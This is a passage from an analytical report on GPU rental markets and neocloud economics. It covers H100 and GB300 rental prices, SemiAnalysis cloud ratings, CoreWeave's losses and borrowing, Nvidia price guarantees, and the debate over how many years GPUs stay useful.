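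Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied that rents were still climbing steeply for large clusters with fast networks, and falling only for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs with slower connections. Musk has an interest in that view because SpaceX rents out GPUs, although it was also trying to rent GB300s from other companies to run its Grok model.

Supply can grow while demand stays healthy, so the two accounts disagree less about November's prices than about what will happen next. The evidence of unwanted servers comes largely from brokers and a few big transactions, and one month of lower prices is not enough to show whether customers have bought too much. Supply will keep growing either way. In June, JPMorgan estimated that shipments of new AI chips would rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

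The H100's rental price was still rising in the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes, while the B300's fell by 5.7%. The 50,000 H200s on offer at $5 would not directly undercut the H100, which rented for $3.08, but customers who upgrade to them may give up their H100s.

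## Was the report right about entry, profits, debt and chip life?

The number of new GPU clouds kept growing after Patel and Nishball's report. By March 2025, Patel and colleagues counted more than 100 providers. SemiAnalysis's first market list named 131 companies, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*. By November 2025, Nanos, Nishball and Shen were tracking 209 (*ClusterMAX™ 2.0*).

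These counts overstate how crowded the market was. They include brokers and marketplaces that own no GPUs, as well as many neoclouds that were not ready for customers. In October 2024, most of the smaller neoclouds had fewer than 10,000 GPUs or had not installed any. Still, the growth is roughly what one would expect if money were the main obstacle to entry.

### What money did not buy

SemiAnalysis began testing these clouds and sorting them into five tiers, from Platinum down to UnderPerform. Only CoreWeave reached Platinum in the first round. Patel and colleagues considered it the only company outside the hyperscalers that had reliably run clusters of more than 10,000 H100s. Many small providers lacked even basic security certificates, and some admitted that they had lost sales as a result.

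In 2023 Patel and Nishball wrote that a GPU cloud could do without security between customers. That holds up fairly well for customers who rent whole servers. In 2024 they explained that an H100 server normally has one customer at a time, and that a provider can separate customers' network traffic with standard settings. But some neoclouds had got those settings wrong, so one customer could see another's machines. Where several customers share a server, Patel and colleagues insisted on virtual machines, because researchers were finding new ways to break through weaker barriers nearly every month.

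Google is the best evidence that capital isn't all that matters. It had plenty of money, yet SemiAnalysis put it in Bronze, the second-lowest tier. Its first H100 servers had a quarter of the network bandwidth that most competitors offered, and the next version had half. These two versions made up most of Google's fleet, and customers on the second lost 10% to 20% of their performance. Lambda remained popular for on-demand rental at $2.99 an hour, even though Nebius charged half as much, because users found many of the alternatives awkward or insecure.

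Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026), in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, estimated the cost of such differences. They imagined a customer renting 5,184 GB300s for three years, mostly for one large training run, with every provider charging $4 per GPU-hour. They then added the cost of storage, support, engineers' time and work lost to breakdowns. In their estimate, a typical hyperscaler cost 10% more than a good neocloud in the Gold tier, and a typical Silver neocloud cost 15% more than the Gold one.

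Breakdowns matter so much in training because thousands of GPUs work on one job. When a server fails, the whole job may have to stop and restart from its last saved copy. A company that serves a finished model can send requests to another server, and for that work the gap between Gold and Silver was less than 1%.

The 15% gap should be read with some caution. Nanos and colleagues assumed that the Gold provider's customer used software that moves work off failing servers, while the Silver provider's customer restarted from saved copies. Lost work came to 6% for Gold and 21% for Silver, which accounts for nearly all of the gap, and part of that difference comes from the customer's software, not the cloud. SemiAnalysis also has a commercial tie to Nebius, one of the companies behind the Gold average. Nebius' *Calculating the Total Cost of a GPU Cluster* describes a SemiAnalysis study, commissioned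 by Nebius, that covered the same three kinds of workload and found Nebius cheapest.

If the 15% is about right, a Silver cloud would have to charge roughly 13% less to win a customer with a big training run. That is 26 cents an hour on an H100 renting for $2, more than half the owner's profit in the 2023 model. Patel and Nishball were right that almost anyone with money could open a GPU cloud, but they underestimated how much skill it takes to get a good price from the largest customers.

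### Hyperscalers as customers and guarantors

The hyperscalers did not use their cheaper capital to start a price war. In 2026, Nanos and colleagues found that the hyperscalers' discounted prices typically fell between the middle of the market and its most expensive quarter, while Gold neoclouds offered large, long contracts at prices near the cheapest quarter.

Instead, hyperscalers became some of the neoclouds' most important customers. By October 2024 Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month with them, despite having its own teams to build and run data centres. SemiAnalysis described another arrangement in 2026, in which a hyperscaler signs a long contract with a neocloud and passes the computing capacity on to an AI lab. The neocloud can then borrow on the hyperscaler's credit, and the hyperscaler takes a share of the revenue without buying the hardware.

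This helps explain why hyperscalers' cheaper borrowing did not drive the neoclouds out. In these deals, hyperscalers profit from their good credit by letting the neoclouds use it.

Neoclouds have another disadvantage that the 2023 report passed over. Nishball, Patel and Cheang (2026), in *AI Value Capture*, found that Nvidia could charge a neocloud twice as much as a hyperscaler for the same network switch. In their example, a 94% higher networking bill raised the capital cost of a cluster by 10%. The added expense is more than a tiny part of the cost, at least for the newest systems.

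### Who made money from H100s

One test of whether returns were "tremendous" is how quickly rental income could have paid off the loan on an H100 server. The table below applies the reconstructed 2023 model to a server bought in late 2023, and raises the purchase cost to $318,000 for one bought in late 2024. In both cases, the owner is assumed to rent out every GPU all the time and put all the income left after hosting costs towards the debt. Owners on one-year contracts get SemiAnalysis's midpoint price at each renewal.

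| Owner | Debt after two years | Debt after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Bought late 2023, three-year contract at $3 | None | None |
| Bought late 2023, three-year contract at $2 | $133,000 | $26,000 |
| Bought late 2023, new contract every year | $50,000 | None |
| Bought late 2024, new contract every year | $167,000 | Third year not over |

Buying early helped a great deal. An owner who bought in late 2023 and rented on one-year contracts, renewed each year, would have repaid the loan in about two and a half years. Rents fell throughout, but the first year at nearly $3 an hour covered much of the debt. A three-year contract was better than yearly renewal only if it paid more than about $2.28 an hour, so the owners who gained most were those who persuaded customers to accept shortage prices for several years.

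If customers had paid for only 80% of the hours, the owner who renewed every year would still owe about $71,000 after three years. Deliveries also ran late in 2023, and an owner whose servers arrived six months behind schedule missed some of the best prices.

SemiAnalysis's advice to owners changed with the market. In March 2025 Patel and colleagues urged them to sign long contracts before rents fell further. Owners who did so avoided the low of October 2025 but missed the rise that followed. By spring 2026 SemiAnalysis counted owners with short contracts among the clearest winners, because they could raise their prices soonest.

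Returns on new long-term projects have since come down. In May 2026, Nishball, Patel and Cheang put most of them in the mid to high teens, with a typical five-year GB300 deal returning 15.6% a year. An H100 owner with the costs assumed in the 2023 model who collected $2 an hour for five years would have earned about 33% a year on the purchase price, before any borrowing. "Tremendous" was a fair description of that return, provided the customer kept paying.

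### CoreWeave's accounts

CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, has grown very fast without making a profit. CoreWeave reported the figures for the third quarters of 2024 and 2025. The 2026 figures come from Fortune (2026) and EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026).

| Quarter | Revenue | Net interest | Interest as share of revenue | Net loss |
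|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2024 | $584 million | $104 million | 18% | $360 million |
| Third, 2025 | $1.36 billion | $311 million | 23% | $110 million |
| Second, 2026 | $2.58 billion | $640 million | 25% | $626 million |
| Third, 2026 | $3.66 billion | $846 million | 23% | $709 million |

CoreWeave's operating income, or profit before interest and tax, fell from 20% of revenue in the third quarter of 2024 to 4% a year later. The adjusted margin, which excludes stock compensation and some other costs, was 5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand*. It returned to double digits in the third quarter, earlier than planned, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave hits double-digit margins a quarter ahead of schedule* (2026) reported. CoreWeave's forecasts imply about 10% for 2026 as a whole, which is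 too little to cover interest equal to 23% of revenue.

An analyst quoted in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". A more generous reading is that CoreWeave is paying for hardware that has not earned anything yet. It planned to invest $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, about three times its expected revenue, and customers had already committed to roughly $132.5 billion of future business.

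Interest also takes up more of revenue when a fleet is new. In the 2023 model, an owner who charges $2 an hour spends 27% of revenue on interest in the first year but only 16% over five years. CoreWeave's 23% is therefore not alarming by itself, and its losses do not prove that individual contracts are unprofitable. But shareholders have not yet seen the returns that a single server appeared to offer in 2023, and they will not know whether those returns exist until CoreWeave's growth slows.

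### What lenders charge, and why

Neoclouds' borrowing costs now vary so widely that the 13% in the 2023 report falls somewhere in the middle. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, compared two examples from CoreWeave in July 2026. Its five-year unsecured bonds, which give investors no claim on particular hardware or contracts, yielded about 10%. CoreWeave paid 5.9% on part of an $8.5 billion loan backed by Meta.

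Meta's promise lowered the interest rate. In such deals a creditworthy customer commits to about five years of payments, so the lender can rely mainly on that customer's credit. Meta's own five-year bonds yielded about 5%, and the remaining 0.9 percentage points of the loan's rate cover the risk that CoreWeave fails to build or run the cluster properly. Because the contract lasts as long as the loan, the lender does not have to guess what the GPUs will rent for in three years.

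At an interest rate of 5.9%, the H100 in the 2023 model would cost $1.34 an hour to own and run, 18 cents less than at 13%. Nishball and colleagues calculated a larger effect on profit for a current project, where raising the rate from 5.62% to 10% cut pre-tax profit from 14.8% of revenue to 5.4%.

Lenders usually advance 70% to 80% of the value of the GPUs. To decide how much, they divide the cash a project is due to generate by the interest and principal it owes, and they want a ratio of at least 1.3. For an H100 owner who borrowed the full price on 2023 terms, the ratio would be 1.40 at a rent of $2 but only 1.15 at $1.70, which is too low. If the owner borrowed only 80% of the price, the ratio at $1.70 would be 1.43, so the owner's own money protects the lender when rents fall.

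Without a hyperscaler behind the contract, most lenders lose interest almost completely. Nishball and colleagues described the circle in which this traps a newcomer:

- lenders want to see a contract with a strong customer
- customers want proof that the newcomer can pay deposits on the hardware
- data-centre owners want to see both before they lease out any space

This qualifies the 2023 claim about entry more than the quality ratings do. Capital was still the main barrier in 2026, but a newcomer often needed someone else's good credit to raise it. Physical infrastructure was also in short supply, although Patel and Nishball had ruled it out as a barrier. Nishball and colleagues named data-centre space as the main bottleneck of 2025.

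Nvidia has begun to supply the missing credit. It typically guarantees a neocloud a minimum price for its GPUs for six years, and in return takes a share of any rent above that minimum. In one example, a neocloud rents out a GB300 for $6.75 an hour in the first year against a guaranteed $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the difference, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52. The neocloud's expected return falls from 40.7% to 25.4% a year, and it earns about nothing if it has to rely on the guaranteed price. But the lender still gets repaid, so the neocloud can borrow. The 2023 report mentioned a "cozy relationship with Nvidia" only in passing, but that relationship can now decide whether a cluster gets built.

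By November 2026, credit had become much more expensive, and some CoreWeave bonds yielded more than 16% (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). Investors demanded that return to buy existing bonds, but CoreWeave was not paying 16% on its old debt. It would have had to offer something similar on new unsecured bonds, and its finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, ruled those out for the parent company at such yields. CoreWeave planned instead to borrow against specific contracts and to raise most of its 2027 capital from customers' advance payments and from suppliers such as Nvidia. Under the 2023 report's model, a neocloud borrowing at 16% would pay about $1.61 an hour for an H100.

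### Six years or eight?

The argument over how long GPUs last resumed in 2025, this time mostly over whether six years was too long. In November Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the big technology companies of exaggerating the life of their hardware to inflate their profits. He pointed out that Nvidia released new products every two to three years, and estimated that the companies would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

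Nvidia replied that its customers assumed a life of four to six years and were still heavily using A100s, which it launched in 2020. Michael Intrator, CoreWeave's chief executive, said that when a batch of H100s came off contract, the company immediately rented them to a new customer at 95% of the original price. Amazon, however, had already moved closer to Burry's view at the start of 2025, when it cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development.

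Some H100 contracts were renewed in 2026 at their original rates, and some renewals run to 2028, which is evidence against Burry's view of chip life. Fortune reported that Intrator told analysts in August that CoreWeave's older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago. A server installed in 2023 and rented until the end of 2028 will have earned money for more than five years, so a six-year life no longer looks far-fetched.

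An eight-year life is much harder to support. Hardly any H100s have been in service for four years, and one installed in 2023 would have to keep earning until 2031. Large contracts and the loans behind them usually last five years, and even Nvidia's guarantees last no more than six. The renewals also came during a severe shortage, when customers took almost any chip they could find.

Newer chips are also far more productive. Nishball, Patel and Cheang found that the best GB300 setup produced about 17 times as much text per GPU as the best H100 setup, although a GB300 cost only about 70% more to own and run. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, could rent for $4.90 an hour, or 28 cents per petaflop of computing power (a thousand trillion calculations a second). An H100 delivers about two petaflops on the same measure, so it would have to rent for about 55 cents an hour to match that price per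 petaflop.

In 2025, Patel and colleagues used a similar method to calculate a rental price of 98 cents, but the price never fell that far because newer chips were scarce. Rubin may be scarce too. If it becomes plentiful, owners might keep old H100s running while earning little towards their purchase price. Eight years of use would therefore not be enough to justify accounts based on eight years of healthy rent.
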